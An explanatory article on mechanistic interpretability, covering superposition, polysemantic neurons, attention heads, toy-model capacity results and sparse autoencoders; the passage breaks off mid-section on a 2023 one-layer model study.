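# Superposition and specialised attention heads in production language models

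## What neurons, attention heads and features are

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network by its internal parts, which are the weights learned in training and the activations those weights produce on a given input. Two of its best-known claims concern language models. The first is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features (roughly, properties of the text) than it has dimensions. The second is that some attention heads, the components that move information between words, each have a function that a person can identify.

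Both claims matter to anyone who wants to inspect a model already in use. Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot internally represents that a conversation is a test. The auditor can look up which neurons fired if single neurons have stable meanings, but if superposition holds, that list will be misleading. The auditor must then train a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to separate the overlapping features, and check whether it is faithful to the original. Heads raise a similar problem. Switching off a head that has one job has a fairly predictable effect, but if thirty heads share the job and each has others besides, switching one off may change almost nothing.

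### The residual stream

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's chatbots, a layer consists of an attention block and then an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron). Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. Leaving out some rescaling between the steps, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

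$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the sum of the first two terms. This running total is the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier blocks have added. After the last layer, one more matrix converts it into a score for every possible next token.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which set out this view of transformers, treats the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever a layer adds stays there until another layer cancels it. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to one. This makes the stream the obvious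 place to look for compression in a transformer.

The residual stream has no "privileged basis", meaning that none of its axes is special. If you rotated the stream and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model's outputs would be exactly the same. So there is no reason to expect a single coordinate, such as the 512th, to mean anything by itself.

### MLP neurons

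In the original transformer, the MLP block computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1h + b_1) + b_2$, and each hidden unit of the block is a neuron. A neuron takes the dot product of the residual stream with one fixed vector, adds a constant, and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to get its activation. It then multiplies a second fixed vector by this activation and adds the result to the stream. When $\sigma$ is ReLU, the classic choice, negative inputs become zero, so the activation is either zero or positive.

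Because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, rotating the hidden layer would change the model's output. The neurons therefore form a privileged basis, and it makes sense to ask whether a single neuron means something. A privileged basis can encourage features to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues stress in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

Many newer models, Llama and OLMo among them, use a gated neuron called SwiGLU, which has two reading vectors instead of one. In the notation of Gerstner and Schütze, whose tool *GLUScope* (2026) displays such neurons, each one adds to the stream

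$$\mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x)\,w_{\text{out}}, \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Swish resembles ReLU, except that it dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. The second factor can be positive or negative and of any size. A SwiGLU neuron can therefore have a large negative activation, which adds a negative multiple of its output vector. Some researchers treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, called neuron poles.

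One neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B shows how much this complicates matters. Its output vector points towards the word "again", while both reading vectors point away from it. Because the two reading vectors are so alike, Gerstner and Schütze expected the two factors to share a sign and the activation to be mostly positive. When they ran the model on about 20 million tokens, the activation was mostly negative, with a positive gate and a negative other factor in 67.7% of cases. The strongest of these cases came mostly before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead", and a tool that listed only the largest positive activations would have missed them. The strongest cases concerned "again" only when both factors were negative (17.34% of the time), for example at "once" in "once again". Gerstner and Schütze found no pattern in the other two sign combinations.

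The two reading vectors are often less alike than in this neuron. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) covers 12 models and finds many neurons whose reading vectors are nearly at right angles but still seem to represent the same concept, so each of these neurons in effect detects the concept twice.

Some models use mixture-of-experts layers, which replace the single MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model used in several recent neuron studies, the chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total, and a shared expert also runs on every token, according to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026). A neuron in such a model can be inactive just because the router did not pick its expert. Any claim that a layer holds "more features than neurons"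 therefore depends on whether one counts all its neurons or only those in the experts running on the current token.

### Attention heads

An MLP works on one token position at a time. Attention is the only part of the model that moves information from one position to another, and it does so through several heads that run in parallel. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head computes a query $W_Qx_i$ for the current position, and a key $W_Kx_j$ and a value $W_Vx_j$ for each position $j$ up to and including it. The dot product of query and key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

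$$A_{ij} = \underset{j}{\mathrm{softmax}}\left(\frac{(W_Qx_i)\cdot(W_Kx_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right).$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. The head averages the values with these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds it to the stream at position $i$:

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_OW_V\,x_j.$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues noticed that the four matrices always act in two pairs. The product $W_Q^{\top}W_K$, called the QK circuit, fixes the scores and so determines where the head attends. The product $W_OW_V$, called the OV circuit, determines what the head copies from there. For example, suppose a head helps a verb agree with its subject. After "The keys to the cabinet", its QK circuit would give "keys" a high score from the position of "cabinet", and its OV circuit would copy the information that the noun is plural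 to that position. Researchers can study each circuit separately, and a head whose attention pattern looks sensible may still copy something unexpected.

The outputs of the heads in a layer are added together, so a researcher can remove one head without changing the outputs of the others in that layer. Heads are a little less independent in newer designs. In grouped-query attention, which Llama 3 uses, several heads share the same keys and values.

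### Features and directions

A feature usually means a property of the input that the model represents, and most researchers take it to be a direction in activation space. They have not settled on a definition, however. Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three definitions and wrote with one in mind, in which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron to. Barez and colleagues require a feature to be a geometric structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it.

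That last step is the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong form, the activations are approximately a weighted sum of feature directions,

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i\,\phi_i,$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on input $x$. One can then measure a feature by projecting the activations onto $\phi_i$, and strengthen it by adding more of $\phi_i$. The best-known illustration comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The weak form holds only that some concepts work like this, and the evidence for it is good: simple linear classifiers recover many concepts from activations, and adding a single direction can change a model's behaviour in the intended way.

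The strong form looks doubtful. *The world inside neural networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that days of the week and months of the year lie on loops, and years in history on smooth curves. Even where a direction works, it may be only part of the representation. Researchers can use one direction to steer a model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues note that the model may also represent refusal in other places and forms.

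### Polysemanticity and superposition

Polysemanticity is the observation that a single neuron or attention head responds to several things that seem unrelated. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) revisits the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition is one explanation for polysemanticity.

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with $d$. A model could use these to represent far more than $d$ features, though the features would interfere with each other. If two feature directions of unit length have a dot product of 0.1, then whenever one feature is active at full strength, the other appears to be active at a tenth of that strength. This interference does little harm if features are sparse,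 meaning that each is rarely active, because two overlapping features will seldom be active together. Small networks trained on artificial data do represent sparse features this way.

Superposition among neurons implies polysemanticity, because there are more features than neurons. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, and the LessWrong post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this can happen.

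The features may be at right angles to each other but not lined up with the neurons. For example, a network can multiply two numbers using the identity $xy = \tfrac14\left[(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2\right]$, with some neurons tracking $x+y$ and others $x-y$. Every neuron then responds to both $x$ and $y$, but there are only two features in two dimensions, and a rotation would separate them perfectly.

The code may also be non-linear, so that a direction has no fixed meaning. In one vision model, just scaling up a layer's activations changed what later layers represented. Or the code may be compositional, like binary numbers. Ten neurons could label a thousand facts with ten-digit binary codes, and each neuron would fire for about half the facts without standing for anything. The post's author doubted that training produces anything so extreme. The author had no concrete demonstration of polysemanticity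 without superposition in a real model, but still expected superposition to account for a substantial part of what researchers see.

It can also be hard to tell whether a neuron's inputs are "unrelated". *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the token "John", so it has a consistent effect on the output even though its inputs look unrelated.

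How researchers can recover features depends on why the features don't match individual neurons. If the features are only misaligned with the neurons, a rotation is enough. Under superposition no rotation can work, and researchers need a dictionary with more directions than the layer has dimensions. A successful dictionary does not prove that there is superposition, because these methods can find readable features without it.

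### Ablation and activation patching

Looking at what makes a component active reveals a correlation. To find out what the component does, researchers intervene on it.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its average. The average is often the fairer choice, because the rest of the model may never receive a zero there in normal use. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, researchers zeroed only the negative values entering the activation functions of a small set of neurons, and the model's scores on grammar tests fell sharply. The same intervention on many more neurons outside the set, chosen to do equal damage to the model's overall predictions, left grammar scores largely intact and did more harm on other benchmarks. Without that control, the result might have meant only that a damaged model does worse at everything.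 When an ablation has no effect, the result is harder to interpret, because later components sometimes compensate for the missing one.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores one attention head's output at the last token. The researcher then runs the model on "The capital of Italy is" and replaces that head's output with the stored one. Because the prompts differ only in the country, a shift in the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris" means the head was carrying information about the country. Patching a smaller part of the model locates the information more precisely. Copying the entire residual stream at the last token, after the last layer, would always produce "Paris" but wouldn't show which part of the model the information came from.

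### Who can look inside which models

A production model is one that its developer deploys to users, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, rather than a small model that researchers train to study. Ablation and patching both require access to a model's weights. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with the hardware can run these experiments. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring model internals, offers sparse autoencoders for the open-weight models Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Olmo 3, gpt-oss and Llama 3.3 70B.

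Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their flagship models private. Outsiders can prompt these models but cannot inspect their internals, so public knowledge of those internals comes mainly from the companies' own researchers. Even research done at a developer may be on other models. For example, the safety experiments in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used open-weight models, although they were part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

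Model size is less of an obstacle than it was, since Cammarata reports similar neuron findings in models with up to trillions of parameters, but access is still an obstacle. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to the Goodfire work, testingthewaters (2026) regrets that outsiders cannot tell whether such techniques apply to models with unpublished architectures, but expects that at least some of the techniques will.

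### The rival views

Elhage, Hume and colleagues hypothesise that networks use superposition to represent more features than they have neurons, which would make single neurons a poor unit of interpretation. Cammarata replies that researchers misread the early evidence and that most neurons in modern language models have one main function. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, accept that some neurons are polysemantic but argue that a short description captures what a neuron's strong activations do. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, make the narrower claim that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream, not in the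 neurons. inneratom-ai objects to optimism about interpreting neurons because larger models need more neurons for each token, even though these are a smaller share of the total.

One view is that particular attention heads perform particular functions. The standard example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. The opposing view is that the single head is the wrong unit of analysis, because heads can share a function or perform more than one.

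## The case that models hold more features than dimensions

Mathematical proofs and experiments on small networks trained on artificial data make the theoretical case for superposition. They establish that a layer can hold many more features than it has dimensions, and that training sometimes produces such a layer. They don't show whether trained language models do the same, because the researchers chose the features themselves and knew when each was active, and nobody has that information for a language model.

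### The toy model

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to squeeze a list of features through a narrow layer and then rebuild it. The input $x$ has $n$ entries, one per feature. Each entry is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix $W$ compresses the list to $d$ dimensions, where $d$ is smaller than $n$, and the output is

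$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b).$$

Column $w_i$ of $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$. To read the feature back, the network takes the dot product of the compressed vector with the same direction, adds a bias and applies the ReLU. Written out for a single feature, this is

$$x'_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 x_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,x_j + b_i\Big).$$

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. Training minimises the squared errors, each weighted by the importance $I_i$ of its feature:

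$$L = \sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

Without the ReLU, a model with $d$ dimensions does best by keeping the $d$ most important features and dropping the rest, because the interference from storing another would outweigh the benefit. With the ReLU, the model still did this when features were active most of the time. As the features became sparser, it began to store extra ones in directions that were not orthogonal, starting with the less important ones.

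### Why sparsity makes packing worthwhile

The smallest example has two features and one dimension. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, works through it for features that are either 0 or 1, each active with probability $p$.

The network could give the dimension to one feature and always output zero for the other. It is then wrong whenever the dropped feature is active, so its expected squared error is $p$. It could instead set $W = [1, -1]$, so that a positive number means the first feature and a negative number means the second. This fails only when both features are active, because they cancel and the network outputs zero for each. The expected error is then $2p^2$. If each feature is active 1% of the time, the errors are 0.01 and 0.0002, so sharing the dimension makes the error 50 times smaller. If each is active more than half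 the time, dropping one is better.

Features can share a dimension only because the ReLU separates positive values from negative ones. A linear readout explains at most half of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features are.

The best arrangement changes abruptly at the point where another arrangement gives a lower loss. Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity of both features and the importance of the second, and found three regions with sharp borders. In one the network ignored the second feature, in another it stored the feature in superposition, and in the third it gave the feature the dimension to itself. They also calculated the loss of each arrangement directly, and the loss curves crossed, which confirmed a phase change.

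Many features of language are probably sparse enough that a model benefits from representing more of them than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues note that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, who presumably come up in fewer than one in a million tokens. But the argument assumes that a network is limited by its number of neurons. If it is limited by computation instead, a mixture-of-experts model can have many more neurons for a similar amount of computation, so the researchers expected such models to have less superposition.

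### Five features in two dimensions

When all features were equally important and equally sparse, their directions settled into regular shapes, including opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. In larger networks, several of these shapes sat in subspaces at right angles to each other, so features in different shapes did not interfere. Elhage and colleagues measured the share of a dimension that each feature gets as

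$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat w_i\cdot w_j)^2},$$

where $\hat w_i$ is $w_i$ scaled to length one. The share is 1 for a feature with its own dimension, 1/2 in an opposite pair and 2/5 in a pentagon.

The pentagon consists of five unit vectors spaced 72° apart around a circle. Each vector has an overlap of $\cos 72° = 0.31$ with each of its two neighbours and $\cos 144° = -0.81$ with each of the other two. Suppose feature 1 is active at strength 1, the other features are zero, and every bias is −0.31.

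| Step | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Add the bias | 0.69 | 0 | −1.12 | −1.12 | 0 |
| Apply the ReLU | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four false readings are gone, but the true reading has shrunk to 0.69. Making every vector 1.2 times as long and changing the bias to −0.45 brings it back to 1, and the trained networks also lengthened their vectors to compensate. The correction is exact only for a feature at full strength. Because the bias subtracts a fixed amount, weaker features are read too low, and those with a strength below 0.31 disappear.

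With the original vectors and bias, the result for two active features depends on which two they are. If features 1 and 2 are active, each raises the other's reading by 0.31, the bias cancels this, and both come out at 1. If features 1 and 3 are active, each has a reading of $1 - 0.81 - 0.31 = -0.12$, which the ReLU sets to zero. Feature 2, which lies between them, has a reading of $0.31 + 0.31 - 0.31 = 0.31$. The network therefore misses both active features and detects feature 2, which is inactive.

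Half of the ten possible pairs of features fail like this, so the pentagon works only if two features are rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues found a regular pentagon when each feature was active 5% of the time. At that rate, two or more of the five features are active together on about 2% of inputs.

The researchers thought these shapes seemed "too elegant to be true" and were probably in part a quirk of the toy model. Shi and colleagues report that a variant with a different loss tends to put features into one large block instead of small shapes.

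### Thousands of dimensions

In a space with many dimensions, the overlaps can be much smaller. The dot product of two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages zero and has a typical size of $1/\sqrt d$. The residual stream in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the typical size there is 1/64, or about 0.016.

If $k$ features are active at full strength, the reading of an inactive feature is the sum of $k$ such overlaps. Some are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel, and the typical size of the sum grows with the square root of $k$:

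$$\text{noise} \approx \sqrt{k}\cdot\frac{1}{64} = \sqrt{\frac{k}{4096}}.$$

This gives 0.1 for 41 active features, 0.16 for 100 and 0.5 for 1,024.

Noise of 0.16 is small next to a true reading of 1, but a layer that stores a million features has a million chances for an unusually large error. Suppose a feature counts as present when its reading is above 0.5, and the errors follow a normal distribution. With 20 active features there would almost never be a false detection. With 50 there would be about three at a time, and with 100 about 700. The number of false detections therefore depends much more on how many features are active at once than on how many are stored.

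### How many features fit

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activations are a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that each feature has a fixed vector whose dot product with the activations recovers the feature to within a small error $\varepsilon$. Linear accessibility matters for computation because a neuron in the next layer starts by taking such a dot product.

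When $k$ of $n$ stored features are active, classical results on compressed sensing (the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements) show that about $k\log(n/k)$ dimensions are enough if any decoding method is allowed. The decoder in those results solves an optimisation problem for every input, which is much more than one neuron can do. For linear readout, Garg and colleagues proved that about $k^2\log n$ dimensions are enough and at least about $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{n}{k}$ are necessary. In both cases $n$ appears only inside a logarithm, so for a fixed $k$ the number of stored features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. With linear readout, however, doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the dimensions required.

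The square comes from the worst case, in which all $k$ active features push a reading in the same direction and their errors add up. Each overlap must then be smaller than $\varepsilon/k$. Since overlaps shrink only as $1/\sqrt d$, this takes about $k^2/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions. Garg and colleagues showed that no arrangement of features avoids the problem. With too few dimensions, some feature's readout always overlaps by more than $\varepsilon/k$ with at least $2k$ others. At least $k$ of those overlaps have the same sign, so activating those $k$ features together causes an error larger than $\varepsilon$. The number of dimensions needed still grows almost quadratically with $k$ when the readout includes a bias and a ReLU.

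A language model may rarely meet the worst case, however. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asked what happens for one given set of active features when the directions are random. If there is no other noise, the interference on every feature stays below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ as long as

$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}.$$

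The number of dimensions needed grows with $k$, the number of active features, rather than $k^2$. With a million features in total, 4,096 dimensions are enough to represent 26 active features with a 99% chance of keeping the error below 0.5. The construction that Garg and colleagues use can guarantee the same accuracy for every possible combination of active features, but only for smaller numbers of features. In 4,096 dimensions, for example, it can cover any five active features out of about 20,000.

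Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, found the same gap for the toy model's own formula, using features that are either 0 or 1. When up to roughly $d/\log n$ features are active at random, $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b)$ can identify exactly which ones with high probability. For the formula to work for every combination, no more than about $\sqrt d$ features can be active, even if the directions are very evenly spread. Their proofs also help explain why trained toy models have a similar small negative bias on each feature. As in the pentagon, the bias pushes the many small false readings below zero, and the ReLU removes them.

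These theorems establish what is possible, but training might not achieve it. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the toy model on 10,000 equally common features, with 50 active on average, and varied the width. In narrow networks, some features had vectors of substantial length and the rest had vectors of almost zero length, even though nothing distinguished the features beforehand. Wider networks represented more features, up to a critical width at which they represented all of them. Even below that width, the networks represented more features than they had dimensions.

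The critical width grows as $k\log(n/k)$, where $k$ is now the average number of active features. Guo and colleagues derived this by treating interference as random noise with a variance proportional to $k/d$, much as in the arithmetic above, and the trained networks matched the prediction. Well below the critical width, widening the network barely reduced the loss, while well above it, doubling the width roughly halved the loss. When some features were more common than others, the network represented the common ones first and needed to be wider to represent every feature. If language models behave similarly, some of the rarest features in text may have no direction.

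### When interference helps

Most of these results assume that features are active independently of each other, but in real text they are often correlated. For example, a passage that mentions Christmas is more likely than most to mention December. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) tested how such correlations change the results. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out very common words such as prepositions, and recorded which words appeared in each chunk of text. They then trained the toy model to compress and rebuild these lists.

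In the networks Prieto and colleagues trained, related words often had overlapping directions, and the overlap helped. When "December" is present, it raises the reading for "Christmas", which is usually correct. They call this constructive interference. The ReLU and the negative bias remove some of the remaining false readings.

Constructive interference was strongest in very narrow networks and in those trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights. Weight decay favours this strategy because it needs less total weight than keeping features apart. Keeping 10,000 features apart and filtering out the noise takes a vector of about length one for each feature, so the squared lengths add up to about 10,000. In a layer with 1,000 dimensions, the best linear solution uses the correlations between features, and its squared lengths add up to only 1,000.

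With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clusters by meaning, such as sports or proper names, rather than a set of pentagons. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions and came back when the researchers added weight decay. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the twelve months lay on a circle in calendar order, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they usually appear with. Other researchers have found similar clusters and circles in language models. The version of the theory with independent features did not predict these structures.

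Relying on correlations causes problems when the usual pattern breaks. Vompa's example is "Christmas in July", a combination the model has to represent but rarely saw in training.

### Computing with features in superposition

So far the network has only had to store and return features. A language model also has to compute new features from old ones, for example by combining "the text is in French" and "the text is about law" into "the text is about law in French". If it can do this for more features than it has neurons, it is computing in superposition.

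Elhage and colleagues gave a first small demonstration by training a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, so 40 neurons would cover only 20 features. When the features were sparse enough, the network shared neurons between features and computed more than 20. In one arrangement the researchers traced, a neuron was used for two features, with heavy interference in only one direction between them, and a second neuron suppressed that interference.

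Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, designed a network that computes the AND of every pair of $n$ yes-or-no features. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would take 499,500 neurons. In their design, each neuron is connected to a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it becomes active only when at least two features in its subset are present. Averaging all the neurons connected to both feature A and feature B shows whether both are present. Other active features sometimes activate a few of those neurons, but the average stays close to the right answer if features are sparse.

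When the inputs are themselves in superposition, this takes only about $\sqrt n$ neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. Those factors can be so large that the theorem describes how the requirement grows without giving a practical network design. Even in the easier case, where the inputs are not in superposition, Shi and colleagues calculate that the logarithmic term alone is about 25 billion for a million features.

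Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that there is also a limit. They considered an architecture that must be able to compute any chosen list of $q$ ANDs in any order, depending on its parameters. There are $q!$ orderings of even one such list, so the parameters have to contain at least $\log_2(q!)$ bits, or roughly $q\log_2 q$, to specify which one to compute. A fixed number of layers with $d$ neurons each has on the order of $d^2$ parameters. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, then

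$$q = O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\log d}\right).$$

For 4,096 neurons, $d^2/\log_2 d$ is about 1.4 million, though the theorem does not specify the constant in front. Storage capacity, by contrast, can grow exponentially with width. Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to the theorem's bound and makes no errors when at most two input features are active. The all-pairs design does not violate the bound, because it always performs the same task and so needs no parameters to specify which ANDs to compute.

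It is less clear whether training leads to such solutions. Hänni and colleagues proved that a linear readout can recover every pairwise AND from a sufficiently wide network with random weights. So finding an AND in a trained model's activations does not prove that the model learned it or uses it.

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply the ReLU function separately to each of 100 sparse inputs. An earlier version of this network had seemed to compute in superposition, but its advantage came from a residual connection that mixed the inputs into the target. When they removed that connection and trained the network on the usual squared error, it computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the other 50.

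When the researchers trained the network on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, it computed all 100 about equally well. Each input used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve inputs. To test this code, the researchers put the activation values produced by one input onto the neurons belonging to another. The strongest output switched to the second input in every pair they tried. The network still had to limit interference, so it made its outputs systematically too small.

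The absolute-value network did share neurons under squared error, so both the task and the loss affect whether training produces this kind of solution. Language models normally learn to predict text with cross-entropy loss, which neither experiment tested.

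## How sparse autoencoders extract features, and what they found in large models

In a language model, unlike in the toy models, researchers have only the activations, so they must estimate both the feature directions and how active each feature is. If the superposition hypothesis is right, each activation is roughly a sum of a few directions from a set that contains more directions than the activation has dimensions. Mathematicians call the search for such a set dictionary learning, and interpretability researchers usually do it with a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

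### From an activation to a short list of features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network, separate from the language model, with one wide hidden layer. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one place, such as the residual stream after a certain layer. They train the SAE to rebuild each activation from a few directions. This training does not change the language model and uses no labels describing what the text is about.

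The encoder computes how active each entry in the dictionary is, and the decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

Here $e_i$ is the vector that detects feature $i$, and $d_i$ is the direction that represents it. Researchers usually call each dictionary entry a feature too, although it is only an estimate of one.

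With more directions than dimensions, an SAE could copy any activation perfectly by using many directions at once, which would explain nothing. So training also has to reward sparsity. The original method adds an L1 penalty, which charges for the total amount of activation:

$$L = \lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert.$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Without the factor $\lVert d_i\rVert$, training could make the penalty negligible by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

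In a three-dimensional example, a dictionary has four directions: French $(1,0,0)$, law $(0,1,0)$, code $(0,0,1)$ and sport $(-0.6,0,0.8)$. On a French legal text, the activation is $x = (2, 1, 0.1)$. To keep the arithmetic short, the encoder uses the same four vectors as the decoder, and the decoder has no bias.

| Step | French | Law | Code | Sport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product with $x$ | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | −1.12 |
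| ReLU with a bias of −0.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| TopK with $k = 2$ | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

All three rules split the activation into French and law, but the ReLU version underestimates both features, and the L1 penalty encourages this. Its reconstruction is $(1.8, 0.8, 0)$, with a squared error of 0.09. If $\lambda$ is 0.4, the penalty is $0.4\times 2.6 = 1.04$ and the loss is 1.13. Raising the two activations to 2 and 1 would cut the error to 0.01, but the penalty would rise to 1.2 and the loss to 1.21.

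TopK avoids this shrinkage by keeping the $k$ largest activations and setting the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that TopK reconstructed activations better than the ReLU version at the same sparsity, and that its advantage grew with the size of the dictionary. One drawback is that every token gets the same number of features, however simple or complicated the token is.

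JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold, which the SAE learns in training. Activations above the threshold pass through unchanged, and those below it become zero. The penalty counts the active features instead of adding up their strengths, so it doesn't push those strengths down, and the number of active features can vary from token to token. A tiny change to a threshold usually leaves the count the same, so the count provides no gradient for training, and researchers use an approximate one. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used JumpReLU in *Gemma Scope 2* because earlier work had found it slightly better than the alternatives.

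The encoder is deliberately simple. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) worried that a more powerful method might recover features that the language model itself cannot read. An SAE's encoder works much like an MLP layer, so it should have a similar ability to extract features.

### Labels, scores and interventions

A low loss does not guarantee a useful dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could give every possible activation its own direction. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature at a time, but researchers would learn nothing from it. Researchers therefore also check whether people can understand the features.

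To interpret a feature, researchers collect passages on which it is active, and a person or another language model writes a description. To score the description, they give it to a language model that can't see the activations and have it predict where the feature will be active in new text. Bricken and colleagues measured the correlation between predicted and true activations. McDougall and colleagues used a simpler test, in which the model sorts passages into those that activate the feature and those that don't.

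Many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if one looks only at the passages that activate them most strongly, so Bricken and colleagues sampled passages from the whole range of activations. A description can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier automated method gave the description "stop" a high score because it mostly rewarded descriptions for covering the feature's activations and did little to penalise them for matching text where the feature was inactive.

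However, as Shi and colleagues note, the network may not use a feature that people can describe well. Researchers therefore also intervene, by setting a feature to a chosen value $c$, which means changing the activation to

$$x' = x + \big(c - f_i(x)\big)\,d_i.$$

Setting $c$ to zero ablates the feature, and setting it to a high value steers the model towards it. In the example above, ablating French under TopK turns $(2, 1, 0.1)$ into $(0, 1, 0.1)$. The 0.1 that the SAE failed to reconstruct remains. If the model then stopped writing in French but kept writing about legal matters, that would be good evidence for both the label and the feature's role.

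### The one-layer model of 2023

Before turning to SAEs, Bricken and colleagues tried to build language models without superposition. They trained models to have sparser activations, in some cases with only one neuron active at a time. That ruled out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

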